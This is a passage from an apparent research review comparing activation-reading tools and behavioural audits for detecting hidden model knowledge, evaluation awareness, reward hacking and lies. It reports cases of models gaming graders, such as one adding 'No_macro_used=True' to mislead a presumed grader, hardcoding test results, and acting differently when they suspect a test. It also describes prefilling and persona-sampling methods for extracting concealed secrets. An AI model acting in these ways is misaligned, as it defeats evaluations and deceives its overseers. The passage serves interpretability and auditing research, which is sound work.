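Several differences between the studies could explain why the oracles did better on PersonaQA, most likely the training data. Li and colleagues trained their verbaliser on LatentQA alone, while the oracles had a much broader mixture. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data did poorly on PersonaQA, and the extra data helped a great deal. But for Claude Haiku 3.5, every training mixture did about equally well, so data can't be the whole explanation. The way activations enter the verbaliser may also matter. When Karvonen and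 colleagues tested this on three tasks with Llama 3.3 70B, adding activations after the first layer instead of the second lowered scores by 1% to 11%.

To pass the fantasy version of the dataset, a verbaliser must produce words it has never encountered, such as "Veloria". Karvonen and colleagues did not run this version, preferring the shuffled one because its vocabulary is familiar. Their result therefore shows that an oracle can sometimes tell which known country a target associates with a name, but not whether it could report something for which it has no word.

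### Where the evidence still conflicts

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released Qwen3 oracles on tasks designed to make text inversion useless. In one task, the target model reads a problem that either includes or omits information needed to solve it. For example, one version says a swimming pool is 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, and the other gives only its floor area. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the target's reasoning on both versions of a problem. They gave the oracle the activations over each fragment and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and when nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

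The oracle's own knowledge was also a problem. The researchers asked about topics that Chinese models know about but avoid, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle for Qwen3 is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3, and on some of these topics it revealed more without activations than with them. A conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without the activations.

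Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of these failures come from the scoring. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which gives an accuracy of 50% even if they reliably give "Yes" a higher score when it is the correct answer. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC on a sycophancy test and got only 0.60, although that figure is imprecise because they had just 20 conversations.

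The two groups also disagree about how much oracles reveal when a reasoning model is about to abandon its approach. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why the model was about to change course. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a text-only reader could answer. Bauer and colleagues found that the oracle's average score on such questions rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text.

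That text-only control may have been too easy to beat, because it wasn't trained for the task. Bauer and colleagues also trained a model with the same objective as the oracle, but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and caution that it isn't strong evidence. If the result were the same on every task, an oracle would offer no advantage to someone who can already read the text of the model they're monitoring. It could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or help to audit a different model.

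### A test in two parts

These experiments suggest a test for whether a reading depends on the target's activations:

1. A text-only control fails to give the answer.
2. When the target's weights change and the text stays the same, the answer changes to match the new target.

To see why this works, let x be the text, θ the target's weights, q the question and φ the verbaliser's weights. The verbaliser's answer is

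a = V(g(x, θ), q, φ)

where g(x, θ) is the hidden state. The text-only control's answer is T(x, q, φ), which doesn't depend on θ. If we replace θ with θ′ and keep x, q and φ fixed, only the hidden state can carry the difference to the verbaliser.

The first part alone is not enough because a control can fail for unrelated reasons, such as refusing to answer or running past a 20-token limit. The second part must require the new answer to match the new target. Rotating the residual stream also changes the weights and could turn a verbaliser's answers into nonsense even though the target's computation is the same.

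A single experiment can cover both parts. Take K targets that read the same text but have K different right answers. A reader without activations can't tell them apart, so it gives each answer aₖ with the same probability p(aₖ) whichever target is under examination. Its expected accuracy over the K targets is

(1/K) Σₖ p(aₖ) ≤ 1/K

The Taboo test uses 20 models with different secret words, and all of them read the same prompt, so a reader that sees only the text can average at most 5%. The oracle's 21% is well above that limit, so some information about the secret words must have come through the activations. The comparison with the earlier method's 4% is weaker evidence, because that method may have done no better than guessing.

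The text held fixed has to include everything the target has read or written up to the point of the reading. Bauer and colleagues recommend checking that the oracle gives different answers when it receives activations from the same few tokens in different contexts. An oracle can pass this check through text inversion, because the activations also carry information about the earlier text. For example, Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's check of 17 × 23 = 391 so that it looked at the last digit instead of using an algebraic identity. The oracle read the same tokens in both versions and its answer changed correctly, but the words "units digit" came just before those tokens, so the oracle could have recovered them from the activations.

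*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) holds the text constant by making differently fine-tuned models produce the same neutral reply to the same prompt. Any difference in what an oracle can learn about their hidden words then has to come from the residual stream. The accompanying forum post reports that an oracle built on top of a model with a hidden word is very poor at recovering that word. Li and colleagues found that verbalisers did better when they shared the target's knowledge, but an oracle that shares a target's training to conceal something may also conceal it.

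The ideal reader for the text-only control has the same training as the verbaliser and receives the full text. It should not be a copy of the fine-tuned target, because a copy could compute the target's hidden states from the text.

Fine-tuning can also make the second part too easy to pass. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the difference in activations on the first few tokens of random text was enough to reveal what the training was about. Ordinary training might leave fainter traces. General chat makes up 90% of the fine-tuning data for the Taboo and gender models, which should reduce this problem.

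### Applying the test to three readings

Suppose first that the target model is given the text "The 54th Directors Guild of America Awards were held on March 9, 2002", and a verbaliser describes the text as being about an awards ceremony. The text-only control produces the same description, so the reading fails the first part of the test. It should fail the second part too, because a target with different weights would normally still represent the topic. The description is true and would inform someone who had the activations but not the text, but for anyone who has the text, it adds only evidence that the hidden state encodes the topic.

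Ahmed Hassan's shuffled biography gives an example of a fact learned in fine-tuning. A text-only reader will probably guess Egypt from his name, so if an oracle reports Italy, the reading passes the first part of the test. To check the second part, the researcher could fine-tune another copy of the target on biographies that place him in Brazil, and give it the same sentence. If the oracle then reports Brazil, the country must have come from the target.

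One such success could be luck, so the researcher would need to repeat the test over many people. Even a method that passes overall can be unreliable in a single case. At 14% accuracy, most of the oracle's answers are wrong. Asking several times can help. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time from a single activation. When they kept only the words that appeared in at least eight of ten samples, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but the oracle answered only about a fifth of the questions.

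An intermediate step of a sum is harder to test. Suppose the target is given 47 + 38 + 15 and the verbaliser reports a running total of 85. Any competent text-only reader can get 85 by adding 47 and 38, so the reading fails the first part even if it accurately describes what the target did. The target might instead have added 38 and 15 first to get 53, or produced 100 without either subtotal.

A better question is therefore which subtotal the target model computed. A researcher could train one model to add from the left and another to add from the right, and use causal interventions to confirm that they do. On the same sum, a faithful verbaliser should report 85 for the first model and 53 for the second. A reader that sees only the text would have to give the same answer for both models, so it could be right only half the time.

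The released oracles seem far from passing such a test. When Jakkli and colleagues asked one to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the target had written anything, it kept returning the same few numbers, and "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers note that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, which they did not check. Bauer and colleagues include a number task in their benchmark, but it asks for the numbers involved in an equation, and a reader could get at least some of those from the text.

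## Unstated content that has been read from activations

Most attempts to read unstated content from a model's activations concern evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results will mislead people who rely on them. Evaluators usually look for evaluation awareness by having a second language model search the first model's reasoning text for remarks such as "this may be an evaluation".

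Searching a model's output for mentions of being evaluated can miss a lot of evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.5%. Unprompted, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility 11.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%.

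The institute got all four figures from what the models wrote, so it needed no activations. However, a follow-up question can lead a model to work out something it had not considered while replying. Hidden states from the original reply might show what it had considered.

Some models write that they suspect they are being evaluated. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an OpenAI study of six models. The models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions studied from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reading these models' text would usually be enough to detect their suspicion on that test.

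### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never suggested in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) to hidden states from the reply, and one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

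They then looked for the same thing across 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's replies and had the verbaliser describe the hidden state at each one. A grader model decided whether each description referred to a test, rather than just to the format of the task. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

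On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On 7 of those 10, no transcript contained a statement of awareness. On the blackmail test, awareness appeared more often in the text than in the readings. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to a statement of awareness didn't mention a test. The method can therefore miss awareness that the model has stated.

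The 5% threshold is also shaky. It comes from 50 ordinary transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, of which the method flagged two. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate in ordinary use could be as high as about 14%. Counting a transcript as aware on the strength of one description in 50 also magnifies small errors. If one description in a thousand mentions a test by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the method will flag

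1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5% of transcripts. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that NLA descriptions were right about general topics 64% of the time and about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time, so an error rate of one in a thousand is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Nobody can observe directly whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test. The researchers therefore changed the conditions and checked whether the readings moved as expected. Besides comparing tests with real use, they made two changes:

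- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like real requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. On all eleven, the readings fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within noise.
- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and those for a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this difference to the model's hidden states raised the readings and subtracting it lowered them, even where stated awareness was zero.

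Someone who saw only the text would probably pass the realism check and the comparison with real use, because the text changes in both. Anyone familiar with benchmarks could recognise an exam question with four lettered options, and many readers would find the story about Kyle contrived.

Steering keeps the prompt fixed, so it is better evidence that the readings depend on activations. When the researchers add the difference, though, the verbaliser may only be describing what they added. The drop after subtraction is more informative because it suggests the unsteered hidden states already contained something related to testing. It still isn't conclusive, because steering also changes the replies from which the researchers take the hidden states.

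### Probes for evaluation awareness in open models

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) reports what looks like a much larger gap between activations and behaviour. The study covers 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. A probe on the smallest Llama, which has one billion parameters, separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.873, the highest of all the models. When Manek asked the same model to classify the prompts in one word, its accuracy was 0.508, close to chance.

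The two numbers are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the model recognises tests without being able to say so. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the prompts, while accuracy also depends on where the cutoff falls. Suppose a model gives the answer "evaluation" a probability of 0.4 and 0.3 on two test prompts, and 0.2 and 0.1 on two ordinary ones. It ranks both test prompts above both ordinary ones, so its AUROC is 1. But every probability is below 0.5, so it always answers "deployment" and its accuracy is 0.5. It would be fairer to compare the detector's AUROC with one calculated from the model's answer probabilities, which requires only grey-box access.

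The accuracy also leaves out the 40% of replies that contained neither answer. That left about 240 of the 400 prompts, of which the model classified about 122 correctly. A model that can't reliably follow the instruction to answer in one word may fail for reasons unrelated to recognising tests.

The AUROC of 0.873 comes from the best layer, which Manek chose using the same 400 prompts. This inflates the score, but not by enough to explain how far it is above 0.5. With 200 prompts of each kind, a useless probe would usually score within 0.06 of 0.5 at any one layer. The best score for Gemma 2 27B, 0.586, is much less convincing. The gap between the probe's performance and the model's own also varies between models. Gemma 2 2B had a probe AUROC of 0.756 and classified 77% of the prompts correctly.

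A more serious problem is that the probe may be detecting the style or vocabulary of the test prompts. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the best probe was at a relative depth of 0.021, the first of the model's 48 layers. By Manek's description, the probe reads the hidden state before that layer's attention step, when each token still has only its embedding. Averaging the probe's scores over a prompt therefore amounts to a weighted word count, and anyone with the text and a list of word scores could match its AUROC of 0.754. The best probe for the one-billion-parameter Llama was deeper in the network, so it could have used context, but its score doesn't show that it did.

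Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of style directly. She trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from real user messages of similar length. She then used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite user messages as benchmark questions, for instance by adding four lettered answers. She added these rewritten messages, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, to the training data for a second probe. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

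| Prompts | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe was evidently detecting layout. Rewriting the user messages in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it.

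Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise the context independently of format. A simpler explanation is that it learned to recognise the four sources. The opening line of a dialogue need not contain any sign of a test, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the rewritten messages, which may have given them a recognisable style. Neither probe flagged any of the 920 prompts from the safety tests AdvBench and HarmBench. If the second probe had learned a general concept of evaluation, it should have flagged some of them.

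*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls its training prompts more carefully, using 16 pairs that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that indicates evaluation or deployment, such as an explicit reference to a benchmark. This makes the probe less likely to depend on layout, but a text-only reader could still notice the wording.

### A model trained to mark tests

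In all of these studies, the researchers knew which prompts came from tests, but not which ones the model had recognised as tests. To supply this label, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents. The documents describe a fictional family of models that put the symbol § in their replies whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training on edited examples made the model less likely to discuss tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

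Whether the model writes § depends on more than the format of the prompt. The symbol appeared in 5.0% of replies to HarmBench when the system prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, and in 94.3% when it also stated that the interaction was an evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict from earlier activations whether § would appear. They used ten linear probes, 22 scores derived from the Jacobian lens, and Activation Oracles, all built on the original Qwen. None predicted this reliably, although the organism relied on fairly conspicuous cues. This is direct evidence against using these tools to detect unstated awareness in individual conversations. The researchers did not test an NLA, so the result is weaker evidence about the Opus 4.6 readings.

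The label may explain some of the failure. On one set of agentic tests, § appeared in only 0.4% of replies even when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation, so the model could have recognised the test without writing the symbol. Training the organism not to discuss tests may also have changed the hidden states that the tools needed to read.

Someone with only the text could sometimes predict the § symbol well. When the system prompt named the model family but didn't mention an evaluation, § appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Labeling every MMLU question a test and every HarmBench request ordinary would predict the symbol correctly at least 95% of the time on each benchmark.

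### Awareness of cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The company studied Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agentic benchmarks, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its broad description of the behaviour includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and reproducing a known solution from memory when the instructions require an original one. A text-only reader could find much of this in the models' reasoning or code.

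Goodfire found the signal by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that probes based on the signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the chain of thought misses. To check what the signal meant, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about designing computers to do well on speed tests. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Both passages are prose, so the signal can't just be a feature of the synthetic code.

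But both passages explicitly discuss gaming a measure, so the signal may respond to the topic of cheating, which could also come up in a model's reasoning about hidden tests. The signal would then be a useful detector without showing that the model "knows" its own behaviour is cheating. The cases missed by the chain-of-thought monitor are the most relevant evidence. A stricter comparison would use a text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe, since a general-purpose monitor may overlook clues in the text.

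Hidden cheating may also be rare in training. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which a check of the output could identify the cheating. Most of the hacks were crude and obvious. The subtler ones, where a probe would have been most useful, almost never appeared, so training had almost no chance to reinforce them. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, by Booth, describes later Goodfire work in which models cheated on maths puzzles by opening a file of answers, which would also be visible in a log of their actions.

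In a less obvious case from the NLA work, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Descriptions of its hidden states presented the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader, but the model's own text contained no such reasoning. Someone who saw the instructions and the script could guess the same motive, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the line.

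Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested awareness of a grader more directly in Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one, so the outputs alone show that the formula affected the answer. The researchers used the activations to help locate this effect. They edited descriptions of the hidden state at the end of the formula so that even numbers were penalised, using the same method that had replaced "rabbit" with "mouse". The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to that state.

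### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

The comparison of models before and after narrow fine-tuning by Minder and colleagues provides the clearest example of information that a text-only reader could not have guessed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), they measured how the hidden states differed on unrelated web text:

δ = h_after − h_before

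They calculated this difference, δ, at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens and averaged it over 10,000 texts. They then used Patchscopes to list words related to δ, and added δ to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered unrelated questions.

Training only on sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. The ten words most closely related to δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added δ to a model trained to give risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

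The study covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A language-model agent received the word lists and altered replies, and could send five prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the organisms, and in 82% when it sent no prompts. An agent without the word lists and altered replies identified the purpose in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

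All 33 organisms processed the same kind of random text, so nobody could have used the text to tell them apart. Reading the activations also worked better than questioning the models, but it required activations from both versions of each model, and an auditor may not have the earlier version.

These figures probably exaggerate how well the method would work on ordinary models. If every fine-tuning example is about baking cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time, even when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this on three models by replacing the part of the hidden state along δ with the corresponding part from before fine-tuning. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. This suggests the traces are a form of overfitting.

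More varied training data weakened the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above the grade for identifying the broad topic. The added data also made the fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B less effective, so some of the traces may have faded because the model learned less. Broad training in the style used for chat models left few or no detectable traces, so an auditor has little reason to expect a 91% success rate on a commercial chatbot.

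### What can be read before the first output token

Content can be read from the prompt's hidden states before the model produces its output, as in the Taboo test and the rhyming test from the NLA work. In the rhyming test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the descriptions of its hidden states already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. Someone reading only the text could have guessed "rabbit" from the carrot and the rhyme with "grab it", but could not have told whether the model had chosen the word in advance.

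An unexpected change of language would have been harder to guess. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not, and they later found such examples in the data.

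Early readings can also show the order in which a model worked something out. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code-execution tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. It is unclear from the transcript whether the model calculated the answer before calling the tool or checked the result afterwards. Descriptions of the hidden states suggested that 491 was already present before the call. This was supported by a separate method that traces which features contributed to an output. It showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote the answer, so the researchers don't think it had planned to deceive.

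An auditor with the weights can recompute such readings later from a saved transcript, but preventing a harmful reply requires taking them while the model is running. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) propose monitoring a model for reward hacking as it writes. Booth reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

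A developer could also do this without activations, by holding back the complete reply until a text filter has checked it. The same filter could check an agent's commands before the system runs them. Early readings have an advantage when a developer wants to send a reply word by word as the model writes it, or to avoid generating a full reply that would then be blocked.

A reading from the prompt also can't predict the whole reply, because chance affects each token and later tool results may change what the model does. Even when the outcome is nearly certain, a reading may not reveal it. In the odd-number test, descriptions from before the answer showed Opus 4.6 still considering both odd and even numbers, although it almost always gave an even one.

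## Trials that compare behavioural and activation-based methods

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether reading a model's activations reveals more than careful questioning by applying both kinds of method to the same models. In some trials, the researchers plant a secret in a model and count how often an auditor finds it. In others, they label a set of statements as honest or lies and measure how well a detector separates them. Behavioural methods have usually scored higher, although the best ones often require more access than an ordinary chat window provides.

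### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the three kinds of secret-keeping model (Taboo, gender and base64) that Karvonen and colleagues later used to test their Activation Oracles. The Taboo words in this trial were "gold", "moon" and "flag", and one of the base64 instructions was to reply in Polish.

In each trial, a small language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from a single exchange with the target. The researchers told it what kind of secret the target had learned, such as the user's gender. In the baseline condition, the auditor received only the prompt and the reply. In the white-box conditions, it also received a list of tokens or features extracted from a middle layer of the target, using methods such as the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder.

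The researchers picked Llama 3.1 8B to audit the base64 models because it can't decode base64 and so couldn't read the secret in the prompt.

On ordinary prompts, where the secret affects the reply, the white-box information significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues also extracted the same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This did not help the auditor, and sometimes misled it, except with some base64 that the original model could already decode. The control keeps the text fixed and changes the weights, so it is good evidence that the improvement came from what the target had learned.

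The researchers then asked the models about their secrets directly. When a gender model replies that it has no information about the user's gender, the auditor learns nothing useful from the transcript. White-box methods still helped with the gender and base64 models, but two behavioural techniques, prefilling and user persona sampling, did much better. Prefilling used openings such as "My secret is:". In user persona sampling, the target writes the user's next message, starting from words such as "Yes, it's:". A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

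Both techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and base64 models. Neither worked well on the Taboo models, because the training had strongly suppressed the secret English word. Both worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. White-box methods also did badly when the researchers asked the Taboo models direct questions, which the models can refuse to answer without retrieving the word.

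An earlier draft of the paper reported much better white-box results for Taboo. The researchers had fine-tuned the models for that draft without any ordinary conversation, which biased the activations towards the secret whatever the text was about. For the revised version, they mixed in ten unrelated chat examples for every example that taught the secret. In a footnote, they call the earlier white-box results unrealistically effective. Minder and colleagues had found the same kind of bias in other narrowly fine-tuned models.

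Cywiński and colleagues allowed only one exchange per trial, so the baseline is also weaker than a real behavioural audit. They acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets just by continuing the conversation.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor a whole conversation and a harder problem. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most replies. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model praises everything an Anthropic researcher shows it but treats everyone else normally.

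The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations in which PRISM-4 displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other set learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe the behaviour, written as reports of fictional evaluations.

A second stage of training taught the models not to confess. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned them on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. In the other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), they also penalised the original confessions. For the first release of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this stage and about 2% after KTO. The benchmark has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them.

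The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and write system prompts for it, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model.

| Extra tool | Success rate | Access beyond ordinary chat |
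|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | none |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | raw completion |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% | control of the text that marks whose turn it is |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | prefilling |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% | as above |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% | none |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | changing activations |

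Scaffolding uses a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs for the target, run them all and return the results. Without scaffolding, the agent has to think of each input itself, and the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

Five of the tools were white-box: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an Activation Oracle. None was a Natural Language Autoencoder. On document-trained models without KTO, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models without KTO, they made almost no difference. On the KTO models, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for the document-trained models and 3.8 for the conversation-trained ones. These two drops could be partly noise, since the chat-only score for each group comes from only 224 runs.

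The gains and losses nearly cancel out when averaged over the four groups. But this average includes steering towards honesty, which lowered the overall success rate by 13.2 points, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about three points above chat alone. Most of that gain probably came from the Activation Oracle and from steering with vectors derived from prefilled confessions, each of which beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest group. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder gave little benefit in any group.

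The tools that read activations also returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, which the agent could not change. The scaffolded behavioural tools could take a hint from the agent and write new inputs to match. No white-box tool helped the agent find the model's habit of flattering Anthropic researchers, and a model with this habit may not represent Anthropic at all while it answers a generic question. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both without KTO. The target model had written messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue.

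Letting the agent choose the prompts for an Activation Oracle might have narrowed the gap, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

The white-box tools were useful for a behaviour that did leave traces on generic prompts. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. On the document-trained version without KTO, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the Activation Oracle. It found it in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

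### Evidence that the agent did not use

A low score in AuditBench can mean that the tool found nothing, or that the agent made poor use of what the tool found. To tell these apart, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model received all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses about the behaviour. In another, a model that already knew the right answer judged whether each output pointed towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

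First, the agent often made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it. When it could prefill the target's responses, it often wrote openings that the target would probably have produced anyway.

Tools could also distract the agent. Honesty steering made some models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. Petri's summaries raised the agent's successes with the model that defers to users from 17 of 64 runs with chat alone to 41, but lowered its successes with the model that protects animals from 60 to 37. The agent questioned the target about a third as often in runs that used the summaries as in chat-only runs.

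The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer. One model writes code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected results. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue to anyone who already knows about the hardcoding. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. It made the same kind of mistake with behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

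The AuditBench scores therefore measure how well Claude Haiku 4.5 uses each tool. A better agent might learn more from noisy activation readings, but it might also write better prompts, so it is hard to predict which kind of tool's scores would rise more.

### Lie detection at Aletheia's Quest

Probes gave very promising results for detecting lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. The tests covered one model and a few scenarios, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. A competition in July 2026 tested detectors on three model families and many fine-tuned versions of them.

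Nineteen teams entered lie detectors in Cadenza Labs' competition *Aletheia's Quest*, in a black-box track, a white-box track or both. Under the rules, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. The organisers infer its beliefs from the answers it gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to lie. Detectors in both tracks could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. White-box detectors could also use the suspect's activations and token probabilities.

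EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led both tracks for most of the month and published its methods. The table gives AUROCs on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | Track | Iris | Notus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Three baseline probes | white-box | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
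| EleutherAI | black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI | white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Iris was too easy to be informative, since asking the judge nearly solved it. On Notus, all the baselines scored close to chance. One baseline probe scored 0.338 for Gemma on Iris, so it ranked an honest statement as more deceptive than a lie about two-thirds of the time. After the competition, EleutherAI ran five of its own linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but ranked lies and honest statements the wrong way round on at least one.

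EleutherAI's black-box detector takes four steps:

1. The judge sees the user's question but not the suspect's reply, and answers the question itself.
2. The judge rewrites the suspect's reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without judging them.
3. The judge decides whether the reply is honest (A) or deceptive (B).
4. The judge decides again with the two options swapped, so that a preference for one letter cancels out.

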